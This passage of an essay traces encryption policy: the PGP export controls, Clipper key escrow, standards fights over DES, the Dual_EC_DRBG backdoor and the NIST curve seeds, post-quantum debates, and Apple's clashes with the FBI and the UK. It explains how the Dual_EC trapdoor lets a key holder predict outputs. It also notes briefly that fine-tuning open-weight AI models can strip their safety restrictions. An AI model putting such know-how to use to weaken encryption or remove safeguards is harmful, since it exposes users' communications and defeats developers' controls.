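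The government's export rules of December 1996 exempted printed source code but kept open the option of controlling print that a scanner could read. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* reports that the following summer, activists bought PGP's new source code in 12 volumes, about 6,000 pages, and took it to Norway to scan. They corrected the scanner's errors and posted the result at the University of Oslo in August. The same code was already on a Dutch site, IEEE Cipher's *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* notes, but nobody had claimed that the Dutch copy was legal. The scanned copy's only advantage for foreigners was therefore that they could use it with a clear conscience.

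### The Clipper chip

On 16 April 1993 the White House announced its plan. The government would offer the public strong encryption and hold copies of the keys. The NSA supplied a secret 80-bit cipher called Skipjack, and engineers built it into a microchip for telephones, known as Clipper. It worked like this:

1. Each chip had a serial number and a unique key. Officials split the key in two and gave one part to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the other to the Treasury.
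2. When two people made a secure call, their telephones agreed on a temporary key and encrypted the conversation with it.
3. The chip also transmitted a short block of data that contained its serial number and the temporary key, which it had encrypted with its unique key.
4. Police with a court order could record the call, use the serial number to get both parts of the unique key, recover the temporary key and listen.

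Each of the two parts was as long as the key itself. If a key began 1011, one agency's part might begin with the random digits 0110. The other agency's part would then begin 1101, with a 1 wherever the key and the random digits differ. Neither part revealed anything about the key without the other, so a corrupt official at one agency could not tap a telephone alone.

Vice-President Al Gore was an early supporter of Clipper. Stewart Baker, then the NSA's general counsel, recalled him saying that every other approach needed unsatisfying compromises and that this one dealt with the issue elegantly. The FBI wanted police to be able to decrypt communications as they happened. AT&T agreed to put Clipper in a telephone, and officials hoped that large government orders would make it the market standard. Its best-known academic defender was Dorothy Denning, a computer scientist at Georgetown University,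 who led an outside review of Skipjack. Her panel found no significant risk that Skipjack could be broken by a shortcut. It estimated that in 36 years, searching all of Skipjack's keys would cost what searching all 56-bit keys cost at the time of the review. This assumes that the price of computing halves every 18 months, with each halving offsetting one of the 24 extra bits in Skipjack's keys.

NIST asked for comments and received 320, two of them favourable. Diffie objected that public-key cryptography had freed people from trusting a third party with their keys, and that escrow brought the third party back. Companies disliked having to buy an expensive chip from a single supplier. Senator Patrick Leahy doubted that any sophisticated criminal would choose the one code the government held the keys to. Officials insisted that Clipper was voluntary, but critics suspected, with good reason,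 that a ban on all other encryption would come next. A classified FBI report of 1992 had recommended prohibiting encryption that the police could not read.

The government made Clipper a federal standard in February 1994 despite opposition. By March, 80 per cent of Americans in a CNN/Time poll opposed it, and an online petition had collected more than 50,000 signatures. That year, Matt Blaze of AT&T Bell Laboratories found a flaw in Clipper that Kehl and colleagues call its "final death blow", but the administration went on promoting key escrow for about three more years.

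The later versions put private companies in charge of the keys. Officials now called the idea "key recovery" and presented it as a service for customers who lost their keys. In 1996 they also offered to let companies export 56-bit products for two years if they promised to develop key recovery. The licences lasted six months and depended on each company's progress. Eleven companies, including Apple and IBM, formed an alliance to work on recovery, and it eventually grew to more than 50 members. Some seem to have joined only to avoid refusing the government outright. Jim Bidzos, the head of RSA Data Security, was a member, yet in September 1997 he wrote in the *New York Times* that the FBI's proposal was like handing the government the keys to people's personal and professional lives.

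In May 1997, a group of cryptographers that included Diffie, Rivest, Schneier and Blaze concluded that key recovery on the scale the police wanted would be less secure and much more expensive than encryption without it, and that nobody yet knew how to build it. In September 1998, the government let companies export 56-bit encryption products without promising to develop key recovery. This removed the main pressure on companies to cooperate and effectively ended the policy.

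### Why escrow failed

Jarvis and Martin tried to find the decisive cause by interviewing participants. They requested 55 interviews and talked to 11 people in early 2021, including four former officials, two industry figures and several campaigners. Most gave the greatest credit to companies that feared losing foreign customers. Bruce McConnell, who co-chaired President Clinton's committee on encryption, called industry "the strongest voice and the biggest factor".

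The industry argued that nobody abroad would buy a product if the US government held its keys, and that foreign buyers had plenty of other suppliers. In June 1993 a software trade association counted 143 foreign encryption products on the market and 133 American ones. At least 48 of the foreign products used the Data Encryption Standard, which American firms could rarely export. Microsoft paid for much of the lobbying, mostly through trade associations, and also supported civil liberties groups. Baker told Jarvis and Martin that nobody had examined the commercial argument very closely. He thought foreign governments might have accepted escrow if they had held the keys for products sold in their own countries.

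The administration tried to get other governments to agree to escrow. A worldwide system could have answered the companies' complaint, because no rival could then have sold a product without escrow. France supported the idea in the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, but Australia, Canada, Denmark and Finland opposed it. The OECD's 1997 policy paper did not endorse escrow. The European Commission rejected escrow that October, warning that people who feared monitoring might stay offline.

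McConnell called PGP "background noise" in policy circles, and Denning thought it had no effect. According to Baker, the NSA expected amateurs and small companies to make mistakes that it could exploit, and worried far more about large firms. McConnell also said that his committee never presented the source-code lawsuits as relevant to escrow in the policy papers it sent to the president.

One interviewee, Richard George of the NSA, disagreed with almost all of this. He thought the main causes were the court rulings and public anger over privacy, and did not see industry as a big influence. Jarvis and Martin doubt that, as a technical director, he had a good view of the lobbying. They may be right, but the other witnesses have limitations too. Neither Clinton nor Gore was among them, and Baker left the agency in 1994, three years before the policy faded. Bidzos and the trade association's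 lobbyist had an interest in believing that lobbying worked. Everyone was recalling events more than 20 years old. McConnell's statement about the lawsuits seems the most reliable testimony, because it concerns the contents of documents he handled and he had no obvious reason to play the lawsuits down.

Zimmermann, however, says that Robert Morris, a retired NSA scientist, told him in 2004 that the agency had worried that PGP's published source code would teach many people to write strong encryption. This account is second-hand, but it could be true even if the president's advisers never considered PGP. The trade association's 1993 survey mentioned that PGP was widely available on the internet, so the program also gave the industry a useful example.

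Key escrow would probably have failed even without PGP. Zimmermann told Congress in 1993 that other people "could have and would have done it", and the trade association would still have had over a hundred foreign products to point to. But foreign companies would have had much less to build on without the academic papers of the 1970s. The cryptographers may have influenced the outcome mainly by publishing, nearly 20 years earlier, the methods that let those companies compete.

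### The internet, free software and a large customer

Diffie and Landau, who both worked for the computer company Sun Microsystems, put more weight on changes that no lobbyist controlled. They were explaining why the government had relaxed its export rules by 2000, a slightly different question from why escrow failed. The most visible change was the internet, which created demand for encryption and made software much harder to stop at a border.

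They also point to open-source software, whose source code anyone can read and alter. Export controls were based on the assumption that a program was a finished product from an identifiable manufacturer. By the mid-1990s, loose groups of volunteers in many countries were writing serious software, and some businesses preferred it. If an American group left encryption out of an operating system to comply with the rules, foreign programmers could add it.

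The export rules also conflicted with the government's own needs. The armed forces wanted to save money by buying ordinary commercial software, but companies were leaving strong encryption out of it because of the rules. Special versions for the government would have cost too much.

These explanations are mostly compatible with Jarvis and Martin's. Without the internet, companies would have had little reason to fight for encryption exports, and officials could dismiss forecasts of lost sales more easily when no foreign alternatives existed. However, Diffie and Landau think that volunteers who gave software away undermined the controls, while Jarvis and Martin's witnesses barely noticed the volunteers.

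### The reform of January 2000

Congress was also about to act. The Security and Freedom Through Encryption (SAFE) bill, first introduced in 1996, would have removed most limits on exports and prevented mandatory escrow. It eventually had 258 sponsors in the House, well over half of its 435 members but fewer than the 290 needed to override a veto if everyone voted. Five House committees approved versions of it in 1999. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls*, two of the committees, Armed Services and Intelligence, made their versions much more restrictive.

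On 16 September 1999, before the full House could vote, the administration announced that it would change the rules itself. By moving first, it avoided a law that would have been harder to reverse. Gore was also running for president and wanted support from Silicon Valley.

The rules of 14 January 2000 largely stopped treating long keys as a reason to forbid an export. They applied differently to different products:

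- A company could sell a mass-market product abroad after a single government review. If it heard nothing within 30 days, it could start shipping.
- Other products could usually go to businesses but often still needed a licence for sale to foreign governments. Systems for protecting large communications networks did not count as mass-market.
- Someone who posted freely available source code on the internet only had to notify the Commerce Department.

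Seven countries that the US accused of supporting terrorism remained off limits.

These terms give some further evidence about who had influence. The first part met the software companies' main demand. The NSA kept its controls on the customers and networks it most wanted to listen to. Volunteers did surprisingly well for people who supposedly had little influence. A programmer who sent a short notice to an official could now legally do roughly what had put Zimmermann under investigation for three years. But officials may have exempted source code mainly because they had no practical way to control it, or because they feared losing in court.

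The reform also came late. Daniel Bernstein, who had sued over his own encryption program, says that export controls contributed to attacks on computer users. According to the cr.yp.to blog's *The sins of the 90s* (2024), 95 per cent of connections using SSL, the main system for protecting web traffic, could use only 512-bit RSA keys in the late 1990s. RSA is a public-key system, which needs much longer keys than ordinary ciphers, and 512 bits was weak. Most encrypted web traffic was therefore poorly protected when people started shopping and banking online.

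The export rules continued to weaken security long after they changed. In 2015 researchers found that they could trick many browsers and websites into using the old export-strength keys, which by then took only hours to break. Engineers had added support for those keys in the 1990s to comply with the law, and nobody had fully removed it.

From the NSA's point of view, the controls had worked for a long time. Diffie and Landau estimate that the controls held back the spread of encryption for 40 of the 50 years they were in force. The agency lost the public argument over escrow but kept trying to read encrypted messages, and later began covertly weakening encryption standards.

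### Are open-weight AI models like PGP?

Anyone can download and run an open-weight AI model. The download contains the model's trained parameters, the numbers, often many billions, that determine how it responds. As with PGP, nobody can recall the file once enough people have copied it.

Most open-weight releases are not unilateral deployment, though, because no authority has forbidden them. A company publishes its own model, usually for commercial reasons. A release closely resembles that of PGP only if a government tries to stop it and the developer goes ahead, or if an employee leaks the parameters. The employee would be taking the company's property, whereas Zimmermann gave away a program he had written himself. He also needed only a computer and some months without pay. Training a frontier model takes a very large data centre, so a government can tell which companies might release one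 and put pressure on them beforehand. Open-source encryption had no identifiable manufacturer to pressure.

A developer might also find it harder to claim free speech. Bernstein's first victory on appeal rested on the idea that programmers write source code for one another to read. Nobody can read a trillion parameters that way, although a court might protect publishing them on other grounds.

Some US politicians in 2026 want to keep foreign software out, which partly reverses the 1990s worry about encryption exports. On 20 November the Republican chairs of two House committees reported that American companies, including Airbnb and DoorDash, were adopting Chinese open-weight models, which were cheap, capable and easy to customise. They called this a security risk and warned that removing the models later would take years, according to The Record's article *US companies' use of Chinese open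 weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen*. They recommended keeping the models out of federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and building up American open models. William Reinsch, who ran export controls under Clinton, made a similar case for American encryption. He told Jarvis and Martin that if foreigners were going to buy encryption from someone, it was better that they bought a product the government knew something about.

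China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies in October 2026. The draft exempts technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. A developer who published a model early enough could therefore keep it outside the rules, as Zimmermann hoped to do in 1991. But officials may get some warning, because ChinaTalk reports that exporters must register the listed technologies in advance until the final list takes effect. The exemption is also weak evidence that developers forced Beijing to allow it, because the ministry said that most AI technology would stay freely exportable, and China may want other countries to depend on its models.

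Computing power is probably the biggest difference between AI models and PGP, which ran on a home computer. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at half a byte each, takes up 500 gigabytes, about 30 times the memory of a laptop with 16 gigabytes. A company can rent a suitable machine, and smaller models will run on a laptop, so hardware rarely stops someone from running a single copy, but it matters much more to anyone who wants to run thousands at once.

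The cost of training also limits how far outsiders can improve a model. PGP's volunteers replaced nearly all of the original program in their spare time. People who download an AI model can cheaply train it a little further on their own examples, which may be enough to remove its safety restrictions, but they would usually need another expensive training run to build a much more capable successor. They depend on a company to release the next version, and a government could still stop that release by controlling the supply of advanced chips or pressuring the company.

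## Writing the technical standards

Few people ever installed the encryption program PGP, but billions now use encryption every day without choosing it, because engineers wrote it into the standards that phones, browsers and websites follow. A browser and a website can communicate only if they use the same method, so a standards body, an organisation that writes the technical specifications that let products work together, can hold a control point. According to the engineering blog Low Entropy, the real value of TLS, the protocol that encrypts most web traffic, comes from the number of things that can use it to communicate. A company that changes TLS on its own has created a second protocol, and it must persuade everyone else to follow or keep translating between the two.

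Government buyers strengthen this effect. US federal agencies generally have to buy encryption products that a laboratory has tested against NIST's standards, and vendors rarely make a separate version for other customers. Programmers then copy the approved method into shared software, so a committee's choice can end up in millions of devices. Engineers and intelligence agencies can therefore influence those devices by persuading the committee instead of each manufacturer.

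### How standards bodies decide

| Body | Who takes part | Who decides | How a government can influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST | Anyone can comment on a draft | NIST itself | US law requires NIST to consult the NSA |
| International Organization for Standardization (ISO) | Experts in national delegations | The countries, with one vote each | Through its delegation and its allies |
| Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) | Any individual who joins a mailing list | Group chairs, then a steering group | Through staff who take part, and as a customer |

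At ISO, a near-final draft needs two-thirds of the votes of the countries taking part in the work, with no more than a quarter of all votes against. The IETF has no members and doesn't count votes. The chairs of each working group look for "rough consensus", which means the group has dealt with every serious objection, though not necessarily to the objector's satisfaction. Under the IETF's own guidance, a hundred people in favour and five against might not be a rough consensus if the five have found a flaw that nobody can answer, and five in favour and a hundred against might be one.

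This rule makes it harder for a company or government to win by sending more people, but it also gives the chairs a lot of discretion. One engineer in the mailing-list thread *NSA voting on TLS encryption at the IETF TLS WG* pointed out that if dozens of newcomers joined to oppose a draft, the chairs could ignore them. A participant who thinks the chairs have misjudged the consensus can appeal.

### The Data Encryption Standard

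In 1973 the National Bureau of Standards (now NIST) invited proposals for a standard cipher. IBM offered one. The bureau had few cryptographers, so it relied on the NSA to evaluate the design. The NSA wanted to shorten the key from 64 bits to 48, and it compromised with IBM on 56.

Diffie and Hellman objected that 56-bit keys were too short. To show why, they designed a machine on paper with a million chips, each testing one key every microsecond, and estimated that it would cost about $20 million. It would have tried all 2^56 keys in 20 hours. At the same speed, 48-bit keys would have taken less than five minutes and 64-bit keys about seven months.

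The bureau held two workshops on the cipher in 1976, disputed the estimate and kept the 56-bit key. It had to listen to its critics but could reject their objections. They had little leverage, because IBM had already accepted the shorter key, banks wanted a standard quickly, and nobody had a rival cipher ready. The standard was also much better than most of what companies were using.

The critics were wrong to suspect that the NSA had hidden a weakness in the eight small tables of numbers that the cipher uses to scramble data. Around 1990 the Israeli cryptographers Eli Biham and Adi Shamir published a powerful attack called differential cryptanalysis and found that the tables resisted it surprisingly well. IBM then disclosed that its designers had known of the attack in 1974, built the tables to withstand it, and kept it secret after talking to the NSA.

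On key length, however, Diffie and Hellman were right. In 1998 the Electronic Frontier Foundation built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days. NIST had already begun an open competition for a replacement. Teams from around the world submitted designs, explained their choices and attacked one another's work in public. In 2000 NIST chose a cipher by two Belgians, with keys of at least 128 bits. This gave the critics the longer key and more open process they had asked for about 25 years earlier.

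### The Dual_EC_DRBG random number generator

In 2006 NIST approved, without a competition, four methods for generating random numbers, which encryption needs for making keys. One of them, Dual_EC_DRBG, came from the NSA. It uses an elliptic curve, a set of points with a rule for adding them together. It is easy to multiply a point by a whole number to get another point, but practically impossible to work out the number from the two points if the curve is large enough.

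The standard included two fixed points, P and Q. The generator keeps a secret number s and repeats two steps:

1. It computes s × Q, drops the first 16 bits of the resulting point's horizontal coordinate, and outputs the rest.
2. It computes s × P and uses the horizontal coordinate of that point as the next s.

Suppose whoever chose the points P and Q knows a number e for which P = e × Q. An eavesdropper with e can take one output, try all 65,536 values of the missing 16 bits, and recover the point s × Q. Multiplying that point by e gives s × P, and therefore the next secret number. The eavesdropper can then predict every later output, including the keys the generator will produce.

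Cryptographers repeatedly warned about the generator. In 2006 two groups showed that its output was not quite random. It was also much slower than the alternatives. In August 2007 Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson of Microsoft showed that the designer of the points could have kept e. They did not claim that anyone had, and no one could prove it from the points alone. NIST left the method in the standard and told users how to generate their own points, but a product had to use the official points to pass the government's tests.

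In September 2013, newspapers reported that documents leaked by the NSA contractor Edward Snowden showed the agency had worked to weaken encryption standards and had become the sole editor of the standard containing the random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG. Within days, NIST advised people to stop using the generator. In December, Reuters reported that the NSA had paid RSA Security $10 million under a contract that made the generator the default in one of its products. RSA denied knowingly weakening anything. NIST removed the generator from its recommendations in 2014. Nobody outside the NSA has seen e, the secret number that would let someone predict the generator's output, so the evidence that the weakness was deliberate is circumstantial, though strong.

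The method was also dangerous to its supporters. The network company Juniper had used it in firewalls with a different Q. In 2012 an intruder replaced that Q, which probably allowed whoever chose the new one to read customers' traffic. Juniper did not find the change until 2015.

The mathematicians identified the flaw six years before NIST acted. NIST could dismiss the flaw as hypothetical because the method was only one of four. If NIST had required designers to show how they chose their constants, the critics would not have had to prove bad intent.

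### The IETF refuses to design for wiretapping

A 1994 US law required telephone companies to design their networks so that police could tap calls. As calls began to move onto the internet, some engineers asked whether the IETF should add similar features to its protocols. The IETF debated the question on a public mailing list and at a meeting in Washington in November 1999, where most people who expressed a view were opposed. It published its refusal in May 2000 as RFC 2804, one of its numbered documents called Requests for Comments.

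The IETF took no moral position on wiretapping. It argued that countries' laws differ too much for one global standard, that tapping features would make protocols more complicated and therefore less secure, and that criminals could encrypt their calls anyway. A case in Greece supported the second argument. In 2004 and 2005, intruders switched on wiretapping software built into Vodafone's telephone exchanges and used it to listen to about 100 people, including the prime minister.

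The engineers' refusal kept wiretapping features out of the common protocols, but it did not stop equipment makers from adding them to their products or governments from tapping internet traffic. RFC 2804 invited companies to publish their own designs so that others could look for faults, and Cisco published one in 2004. Other standards bodies wrote interception standards for telephone networks, and in 2005 American regulators extended the 1994 law to broadband providers and many internet calling services.

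### Mass surveillance as an attack

After Snowden's disclosures, the IETF went further and published RFC 7258 in May 2014. It classed "pervasive monitoring", the large-scale collection of people's communications, as a technical attack that protocol designers should counter where they can. This applies to monitoring by criminals, companies and governments, whatever their reasons. Since then, working groups have had to be ready to explain how their designs deal with such monitoring.

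Firefox users loaded fewer than a third of pages over an encrypted connection in 2014, and more than four in five by 2020. RFC 7258 explains only part of this increase. In 2015 Let's Encrypt, a non-profit service, began issuing websites free digital certificates, which they needed for encryption, and it automated their installation. Google began to favour encrypted sites in its search results in 2014, and its Chrome browser later labelled the others "Not secure". Many of the engineers involved also took part in the IETF, and the disclosures had affected all of them, so it is difficult to separate the policy's effect from its causes.

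While designing TLS 1.3, the version of the encryption protocol completed in 2018, IETF engineers turned down a request from large customers. Older versions let an organisation that held a server's long-term key decrypt recorded traffic, and banks used this to inspect traffic inside their own networks. In 2016 their representatives asked the working group to keep the feature. The group refused because the feature would also help anyone who stole or demanded the key, and it turned down later proposals to add an equivalent. The banks had a legitimate need, but they came late in the process, which probably hurt their case. ETSI, a European standards body, later published a variant that provided what they wanted.

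### Simon and Speck at ISO

In 2013 the NSA published two ciphers, Simon and Speck, for devices with little computing power. It then asked ISO to make them international standards. ISO had accepted the NSA's Dual_EC_DRBG in 2005, but by then several national delegations no longer trusted the agency. Experts from countries including Germany, Japan and Israel asked how it had designed the ciphers and what attacks it had tried, and found the answers incomplete. In 2017 the NSA dropped the weaker versions to win support, but the ISO committee rejected the rest in April 2018.

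Nobody had found a practical way to break the full ciphers, but the delegates refused to trust their designer. A body that judged ciphers only by published attacks could not have objected on that ground. The delegates could hold out because each country had one vote, so the US delegation could not override its allies, whereas NIST could ignore any number of critics. Tomer Ashur, in the Belgian delegation, and Orr Dunkelman, in the Israeli one, were academic cryptographers. Their expertise had often been ignored in other settings, but at ISO their delegations could vote.

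The rejection had some effect outside ISO. Google had planned to use Speck to encrypt cheap Android phones and had got it added to Linux. After objections, Google developed an alternative, and Linux's maintainers removed Speck. But later in 2018 a different ISO committee included both ciphers in standards for radio tags, which shows that an agency that loses in one committee can try another.

### The origin of the elliptic-curve seeds

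The NSA also supplied the elliptic curves that NIST adopted in 2000 for digital signatures. These curves secure the certificates of much of the web (Valsorda). Each came with a 160-bit number called a seed. Anyone could run the seed through a hash function, which scrambles its input unpredictably, and check that the output gave the curve's parameters. The hash function prevented the designer from starting with a weak curve and working backwards to a seed.

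The NSA could have tried many seeds before choosing the ones used to generate NIST's elliptic curves. If one curve in a million had a weakness that only the NSA knew about, the agency would have needed about a million attempts to find one. *How to manipulate curve standards* (2015) calculates how much work such sabotage would take under different rules for what the public will accept, without accusing anyone of it. The NSA never explained where the seeds came from. When the researcher Steve Weis asked NIST under the Freedom of Information Act, it replied that it had no relevant documents, according to the correspondence in his *Origin of FIPS 186-4 Elliptic Curves over Prime Field SEED Parameters*. Jerry Solinas, the NSA mathematician who had produced the seeds, recalled hashing a joke phrase, but he died in 2023 and nobody has found the phrase.

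In October 2026 an unreleased version of Anthropic's AI model Claude found the seeds' real origin in less than half an hour. It guessed that the original program had used an ordinary 1990s random number generator, and it tested 34 possibilities. Several seeds had zeros in the same positions, which is typical of lrand48, a generator in the C programming language. Claude reconstructed the generator's internal state and ran it backwards to the starting number, which was the time on the computer's clock. Infobae's *Un modelo de Claude resolvió en 30 minutos un misterio* (2026) reports that the ten recovered times all fell between May 1997 and April 1998. The seed for P-256, the most widely used of the curves, was candidate number 1,842 in a run that began on 16 August 1997. Valsorda, who had offered a reward for the answer, confirmed it.

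This makes a deliberate weakness much less plausible. A dishonest designer could still have tried different clock times, but a year has only about 30 million seconds, far fewer than the 2^160 possible seeds. This would have worked only if the NSA knew of a weakness common enough to turn up among tens of millions of curves, and outsiders have found none in nearly 30 years. According to ENTER.CO's *Curvas ECDSA*, nobody knows why the program skipped some valid curves, and one seed is still unexplained.

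After 2013, suspicion of the NSA's curves led many engineers to move to Curve25519, a curve designed by Daniel Bernstein whose constants left little room for manipulation. It is also faster and easier to program safely, so the move was probably worthwhile even if the NSA's curves were sound. The agency could have avoided the suspicion by publishing a few lines of code in 1997.

### The post-quantum dispute

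A large quantum computer could break RSA, Diffie-Hellman and elliptic-curve cryptography, and someone who records messages today could decrypt them once such a machine exists. In 2024 NIST published ML-KEM, a key-agreement method that should resist quantum computers. Its security relies on the difficulty of problems about lattices, which are grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Engineers have mostly deployed it in a hybrid with an elliptic-curve method, so that an attacker has to break both.

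An earlier case supports this caution. In 2019 Google and Cloudflare, a company that handles much of the world's web traffic, tested a hybrid of an elliptic curve and a different post-quantum method called SIKE. In 2022 two Belgian researchers broke SIKE with an ordinary computer in about an hour, but the elliptic curve would have kept the test traffic safe.

The IETF dispute concerns a draft specifying how to use ML-KEM in TLS without the elliptic curve. The Linux news site LWN traces the demand for this option to the NSA's requirements for products the US government buys. New purchases for national security systems must generally meet these requirements from 1 January 2027, according to Live Trading News' *KXCO Makes ML-KEM-1024 Its Default, Completing the CNSA 2.0 Pair* (2026). Williams (2025) warned in *NSA up to their old tricks*, a post to a cryptography mailing list, that government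 contracts could compel vendors to support the option even though hardly anyone was using it yet.

Bernstein has led the opposition. When the working group's chairs declared a rough consensus to adopt the draft in April 2025, he appealed, and he continued the complaint that autumn (Bernstein, 2025). In its reply to *Complaint regarding a declaration of consensus to adopt a non-hybrid draft* (IESG, 2025), the steering group found no failure of process but declined to rule directly on the adoption. An IETF official later reviewed the responses and agreed with the chairs. After another round of comments in February 2026, Bernstein wrote a post comparing the chairs to referees who hide the scoreboard and order a replay each time the wrong team wins (cr.yp.to, 2026).

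His allies also have a technical argument. Andrew Lee (2026), who was trying to rally opponents before a July deadline, said the hybrid adds 32 bytes and less than a millisecond of computing. Most browsers use a 1,184-byte ML-KEM key, so the increase in size is less than 3 per cent. Supporters of the draft reply that it recommends nothing. Viktor Dukhovni (2026) argued in the same thread that people who choose ML-KEM alone need a stable description of how to use it. The NSA has said that it trusts ML-KEM by itself, and a single method is simpler to build and test.

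*Pure ML-KEM for TLS 1.3 Reaches IETF Last Call* (2026) reports that the draft reached a final round of comments across the whole IETF on 30 July 2026, after three rounds in the working group. It was still a draft in September, and its opponents have at least delayed it. *ML-KEM Post-Quantum Key Agreement for TLS 1.3* (Connolly, 2026) marks the option "N" in the column for recommended methods, meaning that the IETF has no consensus on its suitability.

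People who fear that the NSA plans to steer everyone away from hybrid encryption may be more worried than they need to be. By April 2026, post-quantum encryption protected more than two-thirds of the human web traffic reaching Cloudflare (2026), and browsers use the hybrid form. An NSA advisory in December also pointed organisations to the IETF's hybrid standard, according to iTnews' *NSA says get off TLS 1.2 to start post-quantum migration*. This is hard to reconcile with such a plan, though government purchasing could still make ML-KEM alone common in some products. The best argument for hybrids holds whatever the NSA's motives, because the elliptic curve protects against both accidental and deliberate flaws in ML-KEM.

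On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published a quantum attack, found with unreleased Claude models, on the kind of lattice problem that ML-KEM uses. The attack beats older methods only at problem sizes far larger than those in use. NPR's *Anthropic has found a theoretical way to crack advanced encryption* (2026) reports that it would need at least 2^1000 quantum bits, which is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. The Block's *'A complete nothingburger'* (2026) notes that Anthropic nevertheless said the result had lowered its long-term confidence in these lattices, which have extra mathematical structure to make them efficient.

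The result barely strengthens the case for today's hybrids, because any quantum computer that could run the attack could easily break their elliptic curve too. It is a better argument for combining methods based on different mathematics that quantum computers are not known to break. According to The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Found A Theoretical Weakness In Quantum-Resistant Encryption*, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, a panel of 21 independent cryptographers, asked NIST to prioritise standardising more varied systems, even less efficient ones. It advised everyone to keep moving to the existing standards in the meantime. US agencies have until the end of 2030 to switch their most important systems to post-quantum key agreement, according to MeriTalk's *Anthropic Research Reinforces Case for Post-Quantum Migration*. A backup that arrives much later will have to replace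 ML-KEM in equipment already in use.

AI companies may now discover new methods of attack before academic cryptographers do, as IBM and the NSA did with differential cryptanalysis. They kept that method secret for about 16 years. Anthropic showed drafts of its papers to outside cryptographers and the US government before publishing them, but no NIST, ISO or IETF rule requires other companies to do the same.

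## Companies that refuse a government's demands

A company with hundreds of millions of customers can change how those customers communicate without persuading a standards committee. It can also turn down a request from the police or the armed forces and pay for any lawsuit that follows. Engineers who could not defy a government alone gain some of that power if they convince their managers.

The law professor Alan Rozenshtein calls such companies "surveillance intermediaries", because they sit between the police and the public's data. His article *Surveillance Intermediaries* (2018) sorts their resistance into three techniques:

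- **Insisting on procedure.** The company stops helping voluntarily, does only what the law compels, and fights doubtful orders in court.
- **Changing the product.** Engineers design it so that surveillance becomes harder, or so that the company has nothing useful to hand over. Rozenshtein calls this "technological unilateralism".
- **Mobilising politics.** The company tries to win over legislators and the public.

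Even a company that obeys every valid order has a lot of discretion, according to the Harvard Law Review's *Developments in the Law* (2018), because it decides how critically to read each request and how much formality to insist on. But insisting on procedure can only delay an order that the law clearly supports. If the company has designed its product so that it never holds the encryption key, it can't hand the key over even if it loses in court. The government then has to make the company redesign the product, which usually takes a new law or a much more contentious use of an old one.

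### Encryption by default

Until 2014, police with a warrant could send Apple a locked iPhone and get back much of what was on it. That September Apple released iOS 8, which encrypted most of the phone's data with a key derived from the owner's passcode and a secret number built into the phone's chip. Apple kept no copy of either. Google announced the same default for Android within days, though slow hardware delayed it on many phones until late 2015. James Comey, the director of the FBI, complained that the companies were advertising a way for people to put themselves beyond the law.

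The engineers' most important decision was to turn encryption on for everybody. Zimmermann's PGP had protected only people willing to learn it, but an iPhone owner just had to set a passcode.

In 2014 WhatsApp began adding end-to-end encryption, which prevents the company from reading users' messages. It worked with Open Whisper Systems, a small group led by the cryptographer Moxie Marlinspike that had published its method for anyone to use. When WhatsApp finished in April 2016, it had more than a billion users, and by 2025 it had more than three billion. Wired reported that only 15 engineers had done the work. Between December 2015 and July 2016, Brazilian judges blocked the service three times for not handing over users' data. Each block punished some 100 million Brazilian users along with the company, and higher courts lifted each one within about a day.

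These designs left gaps. WhatsApp knew who was messaging whom, and Apple held keys to the backups that many iPhones sent to its iCloud storage service, so it could give the backups to the police. In December 2022, Apple introduced Advanced Data Protection, an optional feature that closes most of the iCloud gap by keeping the keys on users' devices. With the feature on, Apple cannot read the stored data even if it receives a lawful request, according to The Record.

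### Apple and the FBI, 2016

Rozenshtein's article opens with the December 2015 attack in San Bernardino, California, in which a married couple killed 14 people. The FBI recovered the husband's work iPhone but did not have its passcode. In February 2016 a magistrate judge ordered Apple to write software for the phone, under a 1789 law that lets courts issue orders needed to carry out their other orders. The software would stop the phone from erasing itself after ten wrong guesses, remove the delays between guesses, and let the FBI enter guesses electronically.

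Apple had designed the phone so that each guess took about 80 milliseconds. Without the other protections, trying all 10,000 four-digit passcodes would take about 13 minutes. A six-digit passcode would take up to 22 hours.

Apple's design still allowed it to comply in this case, because the phone would accept any software that carried Apple's digital signature. Apple estimated that six to ten people could write what the FBI wanted in two to four weeks. So Apple had to rely on procedure and politics to resist. Its lawyers argued that Congress had never given courts this power and that forcing programmers to write code was compelled speech. The second argument built on the encryption lawsuits of the 1990s. The government replied that it had a warrant, that the county, which owned the phone, had consented, and that the request covered only one phone. This last point was weak because the Manhattan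 district attorney already had 175 locked iPhones he wanted opened.

In a Pew poll that February, 51 per cent of respondents thought Apple should unlock the phone and 38 per cent thought it should not. A Brooklyn magistrate ruled for Apple in a separate drug case, but his decision did not bind other courts. On 21 March, the day before the San Bernardino hearing, the Justice Department asked for a postponement because an outside party had shown it another way to get into the phone. The department dropped the case a week later, so the court never ruled on whether the order was lawful. Two senators circulated a draft bill to make companies provide readable data, but it never came to a vote.

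Apple therefore avoided creating the tool, but it won no legal right to refuse. Its engineers later made such methods harder to use, for example by having iPhones stop exchanging data through the charging port after being locked for an hour.

### Britain's secret orders to Apple

Britain's Investigatory Powers Act 2016 gives ministers a power that the FBI lacked. They can issue a technical capability notice, which orders a company to keep or build a way for the state to access data. A company that receives a notice is not allowed to reveal it, as Privacy International's *PI Apple TCN Challenge* describes, so it cannot easily appeal to the public.

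The Home Office sent Apple a notice in January 2025, and the *Washington Post* revealed it on 7 February, according to FIPR (2025), a British research group on internet policy. Later that month, Apple withdrew Advanced Data Protection in Britain instead of building a way into it, according to the digital rights group EFF (2025). New users could no longer turn the feature on, and existing users would have to turn it off. This did not satisfy the order, which covered Apple's customers worldwide. *Computer Weekly* reported that a later court document suggested the order covered everything users stored on iCloud. The document was based on "assumed facts" because the notice itself was secret.

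Apple challenged the notice at the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, which hears complaints about surveillance and held a day-long secret hearing in March 2025. The US government also objected, and on 19 August it announced that Britain had agreed to drop the demand. But Computer Weekly's *Home Office issues new back door order over Apple encryption* describes a new notice that followed, reportedly for British customers only. The tribunal dismissed Apple's challenge to the first notice, according to Computer Weekly's *Court dismisses Apple’s appeal against Home Office backdoor*.

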